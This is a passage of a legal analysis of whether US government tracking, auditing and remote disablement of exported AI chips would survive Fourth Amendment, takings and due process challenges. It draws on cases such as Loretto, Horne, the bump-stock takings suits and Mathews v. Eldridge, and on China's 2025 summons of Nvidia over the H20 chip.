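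The two sides would also disagree about how dangerous data centers are. A data center can train a model that helps hackers, but it can also process payrolls and medical scans. In *Patel*, the Court acknowledged that criminals use hotels but still held that hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous". The government could answer that junkyards aren't especially dangerous either, and that the Court found the trade in stolen cars to be a sufficient risk. Lower courts differ on how much danger matters. According to the Fifth Circuit, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it.

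At present, a court would probably accept that licensed chip exporters are closely regulated but reject the same claim about ordinary American data centers. Congress could change the outcome for data centers by regulating them more fully, for example by requiring a license for any with more than a certain number of advanced chips, along with regular records and inspections. An owner who took such a license would be in much the same position as Burger, though judges who share the Fifth Circuit's caution might still want to see some history of enforcement first.

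State governments may have less freedom to inspect without a warrant. New York's highest court had ruled in Burger's favor before the US Supreme Court reversed the decision. In *People v. Scott* (1992), the New York court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under the state's own constitution. New York officials could therefore need a warrant to inspect a data center even if federal officials did not.

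### Applying the two tests to a location check

If a court considered the chip trade closely regulated, a location check would still have to meet the three conditions in *Burger*. Keeping advanced chips out of China would easily count as a substantial interest. Necessity is less certain. Commerce could say that smugglers prepare for visits, so it needs frequent checks that they can't anticipate. But the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act also accepts periodic audits, and an owner could ask why its chips need daily contact with a server if occasional visits are enough for its competitors.

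The third condition may be the easiest for an automated system to meet. In *Patel*, the Court objected that police could choose any hotel and search it as often as they liked. A server can send the same message to every chip on the same schedule, so no official has to choose whom to search. Commerce would still need to specify what the chip reports, how often, who sees the reports and how they may use them. The June text leaves most of this to the department, which could set it out in detailed regulations. The truck case suggests that an internal instruction on how officials may use the data would also help.

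If the industry is not closely regulated and the check counts as a search, the owner must have a chance to object before being punished. *Patel* does not require a hearing before every message. Commerce could let owners challenge the whole program before it began, or let them keep the records and issue a subpoena when it wanted to see any. It would have more trouble defending a chip that automatically slowed down when its owner refused a check, because the owner would be penalized before anyone had considered the objection.

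## A cable box, raisins and bump stocks: when regulation takes property

A monitoring requirement that satisfies the Fourth Amendment could still cost the government money if it counts as a taking under the Fifth. If the government occupied the property or took it away, the owner can usually win without showing a large loss. If it only restricted how the owner could use the property, judges weigh several factors, and the owner usually loses.

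### A cable on the roof

Jean Loretto bought a five-story apartment building in New York City in 1971 and later discovered that a cable television company had attached its equipment to the roof and outside wall. The cable was less than half an inch thick. A state law that took effect in 1973 barred landlords from interfering with such installations, and a state commission set the normal payment to landlords at $1. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law took part of her property. It reasoned that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, no matter how little space it uses, how much the public benefits, or whether the occupier is the government or a company acting with its permission. The size of the occupied space affects only how much the owner receives, which the Court left to the state courts.

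The Court did not want to endanger ordinary building codes, so it said states could still make landlords provide smoke detectors, mailboxes and fire extinguishers, because no outsider would occupy the building. It also said that a law requiring landlords to install cable themselves might raise a different question, because a landlord who owned the equipment could decide where to put it and repair or move it without asking the cable company.

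A locator that the manufacturer builds into a chip before sale resembles the smoke detector. The buyer owns the whole chip, including the locator, so nobody else's equipment sits on the buyer's property. The manufacturer has no better takings claim, because a rule about what a product must contain is ordinary regulation, like requiring seat belts in cars.

With a retrofit, the result could depend on who owns the added part. If BIS owned the supervising processors that one metering proposal calls for and made American data centers install them in their servers, the requirement would closely resemble the cable installation in *Loretto*. If the law made each data center buy its own, the *Loretto* rule probably would not apply, even though the data center would pay more. That result is odd, and Justice Blackmun, dissenting in *Loretto*, criticized the majority's approach as formalistic.

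Most location proposals would need only new firmware, which adds no object to the chip. An owner could argue that the firmware takes up storage space and belongs to Nvidia, so the law would require the chip to hold another company's property. Judges would probably resist calling this a physical occupation. The majority in *Loretto* emphasized the plates, bolts and screws on the building, and described its holding as "very narrow".

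The owner's better argument is that they could own the monitoring circuits but have very little control over them. The Court thought ownership mattered because a landlord who owned the cable could manage it, but a chip's owner might be unable to alter or switch off its monitor. Offline licensing would restrict the owner further, since the chip would stop working without codes from someone else. This argument is more persuasive for a retrofit than for a built-in mechanism, because someone who buys a chip with the mechanism already in it never had full control to lose.

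### Raisins and computing time

Chips are personal property, meaning property other than land and buildings. Until 2015 it was uncertain whether the strict rule on physical takings protected personal property as fully as land. A dispute over a program to support raisin prices settled the question. Under the program, the government could demand part of the crop without paying for it, and it demanded 47 percent one year and 30 percent the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty.

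In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking. The government could have limited how many raisins farmers sold, which might have cost the Hornes just as much, but it could not make them hand over the raisins for free.

A law that made data centers give BIS 1 percent of their computing time to run its own software would resemble the raisin program. Monitoring software that used 1 percent of a chip's capacity is harder to classify. The owner could say that the government had claimed a share of the chip for its own use. The government would answer that it received only a report, and that the capacity was used to comply with a rule, like the electricity that a smoke detector uses. The government's answer seems stronger, because all kinds of regulation use up some of a business's resources.

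The government also argued that the Hornes had chosen to sell raisins and could have grown grapes for wine instead. Chief Justice Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. The Court had said much the same in *Loretto*, where the landlord could have avoided the cable law by no longer renting out apartments. So a law could not make Americans give up their right to compensation merely because they want to use AI chips. The government has more freedom to set conditions on exports, because nobody has a vested right to export.

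### Letting inspectors in

California once let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a physical taking because it took away farm owners' right to keep people out. Unlike the cable in Loretto, the organizers did not stay permanently, but the length of an intrusion affects only the amount of compensation, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explained in *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al.* (2021).

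This could have endangered every inspection program in the country, as Justice Breyer warned in dissent. The majority avoided that result by making exceptions. The government may require access in return for a benefit such as a permit, if the access is reasonably related to the benefit. *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (Sachs, 2022) identifies another exception, for access that protects the public from a risk.

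An export license is a benefit of this kind, and an audit of the exported chips has an obvious connection to it. An American company that exported chips to its own data center in Malaysia would therefore have a weak takings claim if auditors came to count them. A company in Texas needs no license to run its chips, so the government would have to rely on the exception for public risk. Even if the company won, compensation for a few visits a year would be small. A location check from a distant server is even less like the union organizers' visits, since nobody enters the building and a chip on a network receives messages all day.

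### A 1 percent loss and a total loss

If the government neither occupies a chip nor takes it away, judges use the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court weighed the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the city's action.

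The railroad lost, largely because it could still run the station as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return. The Court also looked at the property as a whole, so the railroad could not treat the air above the station as a separate asset that had lost all its value. Likewise, a chip owner could not treat the 1 percent of capacity lost to monitoring as separate property that the government had taken completely.

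Suppose that an American company bought 10,000 chips for $30,000 each before anyone required monitoring. Assume also that a chip's market value is proportional to its computing capacity, that the price has not changed since the purchase, and that a disabled chip is worth nothing. If new firmware uses 1 percent of the capacity, the loss is

0.01 × $30,000 = $300 per chip, or $3 million in total

If the government permanently disables the chips, the loss is $30,000 each, or $300 million.

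The $300 loss would almost certainly not be a taking. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which owners received no compensation after losing about 75 percent and 92.5 percent of their property's value. But courts measure the loss by the change in market value, which could exceed the value of the lost capacity. If customers distrusted monitored chips and paid 10 percent less for them, the owner would lose $3,000 per chip. Under those cases, that loss would still be far too small to be a taking. The character of the government's action would not help the owner much either, because the monitoring would apply to many companies and serve national security.

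Expectations change the result more when the loss is large:

| | Monitoring uses 1 percent of capacity | Government permanently disables the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Owner bought the chip before any such rule | $300 loss, almost certainly no taking | $30,000 loss, strong claim |
| Owner bought the chip knowing of the rule | Probably no loss, because the price was lower | Weak claim if the rule allowed disablement for this reason, otherwise still fairly strong |

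On the same assumptions, a buyer who knows that monitoring will use 1 percent of a chip should pay only about $29,700 for the chip, and then loses nothing when the monitoring starts. Similarly, a buyer who accepted a license allowing BIS to disable the chip if it went to China could hardly complain if BIS did so. But that license would not have led the buyer to expect a shutdown based on, say, the kind of model it was training in Malaysia.

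Knowing about a rule does not automatically defeat a claim. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court let a landowner challenge restrictions on filling wetlands, even though they predated his ownership. But the Court said in *Concrete Pipe* that companies in a regulated field should expect later laws to strengthen the rules, so they cannot always reasonably rely on the absence of a specific rule. Exporters of AI chips are in that position because BIS has repeatedly tightened its controls since 2022. A domestic data center operator could more reasonably say that it expected to use its chips without telling the government.

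An owner who suffers a total loss might also win without the balancing test. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), depriving land of all economically beneficial use is a taking. But the Supreme Court suggested in the same case that owners of personal property should expect new commercial regulation, which might even make the property worthless. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most claims for money against the United States, has sometimes applied the *Lucas* rule to personal property anyway.

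An owner of disabled chips would therefore do better to argue that the government had effectively taken the chips themselves. Two wartime cases that the Court discussed in *Loretto* suggest how judges might respond. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Court found a taking because officials had assumed possession and control. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The Court found no taking, since the government had not occupied or used the closed mines.

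Ordering a data center to stop using its chips for a month would be like the order that closed the gold mines. Sending the chips a command that the owner could not refuse would be closer to assuming control of them, though the government still would not be using them. If the command permanently destroyed the chips' ability to compute, the recent bump stock cases would probably be a better guide than either mining case.

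### The order to destroy bump stocks

A bump stock replaces the rear part of a semiautomatic rifle and uses the recoil to make it fire rapidly. After a gunman with these devices killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency (ATF) classified bump stocks as machine guns. It gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them and offered no payment.

In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by a gun owner and a shop for compensation for their bump stocks. Congress had banned the possession of most machine guns in 1986, before these bump stocks existed. The owners accepted for the sake of their claim that ATF had correctly interpreted the ban to cover them. The court reasoned that, on that assumption, the owners had never had a right to keep the devices, so the government had taken nothing from them.

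The court stressed that the 1986 law was a specific ban that described how the prohibited weapons worked, and distinguished it from a law that states a broad goal and lets an agency regulate later. ECRA is more like the second kind of law, at least for chips that stay in the United States. A company that bought chips in 2025 did not acquire them subject to an unwritten duty to install a meter. But if Congress required a working locator in every chip sold from 2028 on, anyone who bought one of those chips would own it subject to that requirement.

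The Federal Circuit also held in *McCutchen* that ATF's advice letters created no property right. ATF had written ten letters between 2008 and 2017 saying that various bump stocks were legal, but it had warned in its handbook that it could correct such letters. A data center that had relied on BIS's 2009 advice about selling computing power over a network would probably get no property right from that advice either.

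In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the assumption behind *McCutchen* when it held in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns. Owners who had lost earlier then reopened their case. The government argued that it had taken nothing, because the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims rejected this argument in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025). Relying on *Horne*, he held that a legal order to destroy or surrender property is enough for a physical taking. A Texas federal court also refused to dismiss a bump-stock takings claim in *Lane v. United States*.

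The same reasoning could apply to a law that made companies permanently disable chips they already owned. The companies would still have the disabled chips, whereas the bump stocks were gone, but the difference would hardly matter for a data center. However, the judges in these early rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, and one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

The government has more freedom to seize contraband without paying for it. In *Acadia Technology v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to a company after customs officials seized its goods over counterfeit trademarks, and courts could treat smuggled chips similarly. Even an innocent owner may get nothing if the government needs the property as evidence. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors kept a wholesaler's drugs until they expired, and the Federal Circuit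 found no taking. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so an owner whose chips were held as evidence in a long smuggling case could suffer a similar loss.

### Data from the chip

A company's trade secrets can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose some of its research data and use the data to judge competitors' applications. Monsanto had submitted the data to get its products registered, which it had to do before selling them. The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had handed the data over:

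- **Before October 1972**, the law did not promise to keep such data secret, so Monsanto could not reasonably have relied on secrecy.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law did promise to protect trade secrets. Disclosing or using them against that promise could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew what EPA could do with the data and submitted it anyway in return for registration, so there was no taking.

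A chip exporter that applied for a license knowing what data BIS would receive and how BIS could use it would be in Monsanto's position after 1978. If the exporter had supplied the data under ECRA's confidentiality rule and Congress later allowed publication, it could make the claim that Monsanto made about the middle period.

In the raisin case, Roberts limited *Monsanto* by treating permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable benefit. He did not treat permission to sell raisins, which are "healthy snacks", the same way. The government would presumably compare advanced AI chips to pesticides. That comparison works for exports, which already need licenses. It is less convincing for an American company that only wants to run chips it owns, because the government would be offering nothing in return for the data.

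The data would also have to be a trade secret. A chip's location usually isn't one, but a detailed record of a company's training runs might be. Even then, giving the record to BIS would not by itself destroy the secret. The harm to Monsanto was that competitors would benefit from its research. BIS could avoid most such claims by keeping the records confidential and using them only for enforcement.

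Courts sometimes protect trade secrets from disclosure rules that apply to dangerous products. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients in each brand of cigarette public. The court ruled this way despite the state's argument that tobacco companies accepted the disclosure by selling there.

### Losing a market

Export controls can make a chip less valuable without altering it, and owners rarely get compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders had legally acquired Native American artifacts containing eagle feathers, but federal law then banned selling them. The U.S. Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. It considered the loss of future profits a weak basis for a claim.

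A chip reseller that cannot get a license for Malaysia is better off than the feather traders, since it can sell the same chips in the United States or rent out their computing power. A chip made for one foreign market is a harder case. In 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the United States began requiring a license to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia still owned the chips and could try to sell them elsewhere. A court would probably have treated most of the loss as the result of a risk Nvidia took by designing a product around export rules that had already changed several times.

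The license is not property either. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit refused to compensate a company after the government revoked its permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. A company that lost its export license for refusing location verification would face the same precedent. The Chip Security Act's check on used chips that change hands abroad is also unlikely to be a taking, since the owner can still use the chips and can sell them after the check.

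### Payment after the fact

A takings claim rarely stops a federal program because the usual remedy is payment, which owners can sue for in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. Monsanto persuaded a trial court to block the pesticide law, but the Supreme Court reversed because the company could seek compensation later. A data center would usually have to install the meter before suing. Whether it should get a hearing before the government switches off its chips is a separate question of due process.

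*Horne* is a partial exception. The Hornes kept their raisins, and the Court let them use the Fifth Amendment as a defense against the fine. A data center that refused to surrender a chip, or to let BIS attach its own equipment, could try the same defense. The risk would be serious, because the data center would owe the fine if the judges decided the rule only restricted use.

Payment can also take a long time. The bump-stock owners destroyed their property by March 2019. In August 2026, Judge Prost of the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal because the lower court had not yet issued a final judgment. One manufacturer, Slide Fire, says it lost more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, which comes to between $30 million and $102 million. Compensation normally depends on what the property was worth when the government took it. If a $30,000 chip lost its value evenly over five years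 and was disabled after two, its owner could claim only $18,000. The owner generally could not recover the profits the chip would have earned.

If a court later struck down the monitoring rule, owners might recover some of their compliance costs through an illegal exaction claim, which covers money the government unlawfully made someone pay. In *Aerolineas Argentinas v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit let airlines seek the return of money they had spent housing and guarding asylum seekers, because the government should have borne that cost. In another ruling in the bump-stock case, Smith (2026) allowed Slide Fire to seek the cost of destroying its devices, reasoning that the company had saved the government the expense. A chip exporter that had paid auditors to do work BIS inspectors would otherwise have done could make a similar claim. An exporter that had paid engineers to write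 firmware would have a harder time, because BIS would probably never have paid for that work itself.

The government's main financial risk, then, is disabling chips that people already own. By the figures in the earlier example, compensating owners for a million disabled chips would cost $30 billion. If a court unexpectedly required payment for a 1 percent loss of capacity, the bill for a million chips would be $300 million. Congress could avoid that dispute by offering in advance to pay for retrofits, as it did for older telephone equipment under CALEA.

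## Technology that can stop a car, and the remote disablement of chips

Owners are compensated after a chip is disabled, so compensation does not settle whether the government may disable it without warning. Congress ordered similar technology for cars in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, under which new passenger cars would need equipment that detects an impaired driver and stops or limits the car. Five years later, the responsible agency has not formally proposed a rule, largely because the available equipment makes too many mistakes. Mistakes matter for chips too, because an owner can probably demand more warning before a system that is often wrong disables a chip.

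### The mandate for cars

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths. Section 24220 requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to mandate equipment that detects impairment from how someone drives, detects blood alcohol at or above the limit, or does both. If it detects either, the equipment must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must also work passively. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early request for public comment, interprets this as working without any direct action by the people in the car, which would rule out a breathalyzer that the driver has to blow into.

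The deadline for a final rule was November 15, 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. Any rule must also satisfy an older vehicle safety law, which requires that carmakers be able to know in advance whether a car will pass the government's test. NHTSA told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that it had found no product on the market that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. The agency also had not decided what a car should do if it detected impairment during a drive, since stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous.

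Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors annually, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. That range seems low, because 0.1 percent of all trips is 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. On those figures, a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would stop nearly two sober drivers for every drunk one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NHTSA that even 99.99 percent accuracy would be unacceptable.

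### The argument over "kill switch"

Opponents call the equipment a kill switch. The Floridian's *Killswitch Engage* reports their fear that it would let the government monitor and control people's cars. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, answers that the government will not be turning off cars remotely, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the label. The statute's definition does not require a connection to the government, and the car would make the decision from its own sensors. But the opponents are right that a driver could lose the use of a car because the equipment misjudged them, and the definition mentions no way to appeal.

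Several members of Congress have tried to stop the rule before it is issued. In January 2026, the House rejected an amendment to block its funding, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. The New American, which opposes the mandate, gives the vote as 164–268, with 57 Republicans against the amendment. Two Republicans then drafted amendments to repeal the mandate: Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*.

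Opponents did better in committee, where the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–27 on June 4 for a spending bill that would deny money for the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reported. The bill says the Transportation Department "may study" the technology instead. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) objected that the law would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported that Representative Scott Perry was still promoting a separate repeal bill in July because of privacy and cost. By October 24, when *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026) criticized the mandate, NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule.

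Courts have therefore had no rule to review. If NHTSA issues one, it will apply only to cars built after the rule takes effect, so buyers will know about the equipment. An order to disable chips that companies already own would be harder to defend.

### Chips that stop without permission

"Kill switch" is a more accurate name for some of the chip proposals. In one version of offline licensing that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired license drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a training run that usually takes a week would take almost two years. In another design, expiry causes faults that make the chip useless until it gets a new license. A third would permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if someone tampered with its case.

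The two systems also fail differently. A car runs unless its sensors detect a problem, whereas a licensed chip needs continuing permission to run. If the license server broke down for long enough, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. Geofencing has the same drawback, because a slow connection could prevent a chip in Malaysia from proving that it was not in China.

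No US law requires any of this, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require it. Ansari thinks the designs are technically plausible but need more research. He considers remote disablement politically speculative, because many countries would object to a foreign government being able to switch off their computers. Some researchers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes remote enforcement among the options for governments and recommends "substantive and procedural safeguards" for all controls on computing.

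### Why a shutdown may be a seizure

The government would have a weak argument that shutting down a chip is not a Fourth Amendment seizure. It could argue that a shutdown does not meaningfully interfere with possession because the owner still has the chip, but a company has little reason to possess an AI chip except to run it. In *Jacobsen*, the case about the damaged FedEx package, the Supreme Court treated the destruction of a trace of the powder during testing as a seizure, although a reasonable one.

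The owner also would not have to show that the government had learned anything private. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), sheriff's deputies stood by while a landlord's workers tore a family's mobile home from its foundation and towed it away. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure even though nobody had searched the home. A data center owner with a weak privacy claim over the location of its chips could therefore still have a strong claim against a shutdown.

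A reasonable seizure does not always require a warrant. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed tax agents collecting a debt to seize a company's cars from streets and other open places without a warrant, but not to enter the company's office without one. Officials could send a remote command without entering a data center, which helps the government argue that it needs no warrant. The owner could reply that the command had the same effect as an agent walking in and removing the chip. No court appears to have decided which comparison is better.

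### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. This usually means that the owner must get notice and a chance to object before losing the property. The main test for how much process is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical records and letting him respond in writing. He could get a full hearing only later, with back pay if he won. The Supreme Court found this sufficient after weighing three things:

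- how much the loss matters to the person, including how long a mistaken loss would last
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost partly because the decision depended mostly on doctors' reports, which he could answer in writing. In many disputes about a chip's location, the owner could similarly send shipping records, or a photograph of the serial number if officials trusted it, and a formal hearing would add little.

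The government may sometimes act against property before notifying its owner. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), officials in Puerto Rico seized a yacht after finding marijuana on board. They did not warn the leasing company that owned it, which had not known about the drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure because it served an important public purpose, the yacht could have been moved if officials had given notice, and government officials, rather than a self-interested private party, had decided to seize it.

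The Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Police had found drugs in Good's house in Hawaii, and more than four years later the federal government seized the house and land without telling him first. The Court held, five to four, that he should have had notice and a hearing, because a house cannot be moved and the government could have prevented its sale by less drastic means.

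A smuggled chip can be moved as easily as a yacht, but an expiring license would stop it wherever it was, even if the smuggler disconnected it from the internet. The government would then have less reason to hurry than the officials who seized the yacht. It would have a better case for immediate action if thousands of chips were about to finish training a dangerous model, because a shutdown after training would be too late.

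The right to notice applies even when the government acts on national security grounds. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered an American company with Chinese owners to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But the same court had held in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (1999) that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. Many foreign chip owners would therefore have to rely on whatever notice the statute or their contracts gave them.

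### When an owner's interest begins

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these rules to a system in which companies would need government approval to train or release advanced AI models. They see little risk from the broader claim that such regulation is unconstitutional even if the procedure is fair, because Americans have no fundamental right to technological innovation. A developer could complain of unequal treatment if officials singled it out for no rational reason, but Mark and Scher expect this to be rare.

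Mark and Scher take procedural claims more seriously. A due process claim requires a legitimate entitlement to the property or permission, and it isn't obvious when a developer gets one. They think courts are unlikely to recognize an entitlement before the model exists, although money already spent on it might support a claim. They advise legislators to specify when the entitlement begins and to let licenses lapse unless the developer renews them. They base this advice on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract. He had no right to a hearing because his right to the job had ended with the contract.

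This advice works less well for chips. A developer without a license may have only a hope of getting one, whereas a data center that has paid $30,000 for a chip still owns it after the license code expires. If Congress required a retrofit, an owner could argue that the government had turned a permanent right into a temporary one and then relied on the expiry to avoid a hearing. The government would have a better answer if the buyer had agreed at the time of purchase that the chip would run for a year at a time. Even then, the buyer might reasonably expect renewal as long as it followed the rules.

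Mark and Scher also discuss *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers involved in an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give the driver a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was liable. By the same reasoning, a rule that disabled chips for being in China should give the owner a chance to show that the chips were somewhere else. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow exceptions in an emergency, as they have for diseased food, and argue that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous. That danger might justify stopping a particular training run, but one chip that fails to respond to a location check is hardly an emergency.

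### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose that a server checks one million chips once a day, and that each chip in its proper place has the same small chance of failing. The number of false alarms per day is then the number of chips multiplied by the false-alarm rate:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

At a rate of 1 in a million, it is only one. The last row of the table also assumes that smugglers move ten chips a day and that the system detects all of them.

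| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 100 | 1 |
| False alarms per year | 36,500 | 365 |
| False alarms for an owner of 10,000 chips | One a day | One every 100 days |
| Share of flagged chips that had really moved | 9 percent | 91 percent |

The government could correctly describe the less accurate system as 99.99 percent accurate, and an owner could also correctly answer that 91 percent of the chips it flagged were where they belonged. The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed similarly about how often officials wrongly stopped benefits, with figures from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on which cases they counted. The owner's figure seems more relevant to a shutdown, since only the owners of flagged chips would lose anything. It also affects the Fourth Amendment claim, because a failed check that is wrong ten times out of eleven is poor evidence for a seizure.

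Mistakenly disabling a chip does much less harm if the government can reverse it. If a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, a day without it costs the owner about $16, so a hundred mistaken one-day shutdowns would cost owners about $1,600. If the system instead disabled the chips permanently by blowing their fuses, the same hundred mistakes would destroy $3 million worth of chips. A court would be much more likely to require a hearing before a permanent shutdown.

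Even a short shutdown of one chip can be expensive during a large training run, because the other chips may have to sit idle. If one false alarm stopped a 10,000-chip cluster for a day, the loss would be about $164,000. False alarms would also tend to come in groups. A damaged cable could make every chip in a data center fail its check at once, even if the average rate of false alarms was very low.

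Formal hearings for 36,500 false alarms a year would heavily burden BIS, while hearings for 365 would be manageable. This complicates the *Mathews* analysis, because an inaccurate system makes hearings both more valuable to owners and more expensive for the government. A cheaper safeguard, such as another automatic check followed by an email to the owner, would probably resolve this problem.

### Warnings and reduced speed

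If a chip stopped only after failing two daily checks in a row, and the two failures were unrelated, the chance of a mistake would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, or about one wrongly disabled chip every 100 days in the whole system. Real failures are often related, since a broken connection may stay broken overnight, so a second check would reduce mistakes by less than this. A two-week warning would also give the owner time to repair the connection or send evidence.

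In most cases, the warning would do little to weaken enforcement. A two-week delay is less than 1 percent of a chip's five-year life, so a smuggler would gain very little from it. BIS could keep a faster procedure for large groups of chips that failed together, if it had other evidence that they had moved.

A warning would also make the shutdown easier to defend. In *Saukstelis v. City of Chicago* (1991), a federal appeals court let the city clamp the wheels of cars whose owners had unpaid parking tickets. The city did not have to hold another hearing before clamping a car because the owners had already had chances to contest the tickets. A chip owner who ignored two weeks of warnings would be in a similar position.

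Slowing a chip would do less harm than disabling it, but would still require due process. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man could still live in his house after a court put a claim on it to secure a possible debt, but the claim made the house harder to sell or borrow against. The Supreme Court held that even this partial loss required due process, and that he should have had a hearing first. If a chip were slowed to half speed, a prompt hearing afterward might be enough because the chip could still do useful work, but a court would probably treat a chip slowed to 1 percent as disabled, since it would be almost worthless.

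The government could also penalize owners for refusing a check instead of for moving the chip. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's license for 90 days, without a prior hearing, for refusing a breath test. A police officer had reported the refusal firsthand, and the driver could get a hearing immediately after the suspension. An owner who told BIS that it would not allow location checks would be much like that driver, but an owner whose chip failed to reply would not, because a broken cable could also be the cause.

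## China's inquiry into Nvidia's H20 chip

Tracking or disabling a chip can also break the law of the country it is in. Foreign owners have few US constitutional rights, so a Chinese owner's main protection is Chinese law. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer claims that outsiders could track and switch off its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and no US law required such functions. The CAC appears never to have published a finding, but China has since added laws that could block a US monitoring requirement.

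### What the regulator said

The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume H20 sales to China, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the CAC claimed that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It mentioned that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) and submit supporting documents, but did not describe any particular flaw in the H20.

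The timing suggests that the CAC was at least as worried about American policy as about the chip. The Chip Security Act, then still a bill, had been introduced two months earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a White House plan had also recommended exploring location verification the week before.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All three let officials summon a company over serious risks, and a summons is not normally a penalty. The provision that Geopolitechs identifies in the Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", a term that fits a chip seller poorly. The Data Security Law's provision is broader, covering any organization whose data processing creates a serious risk.

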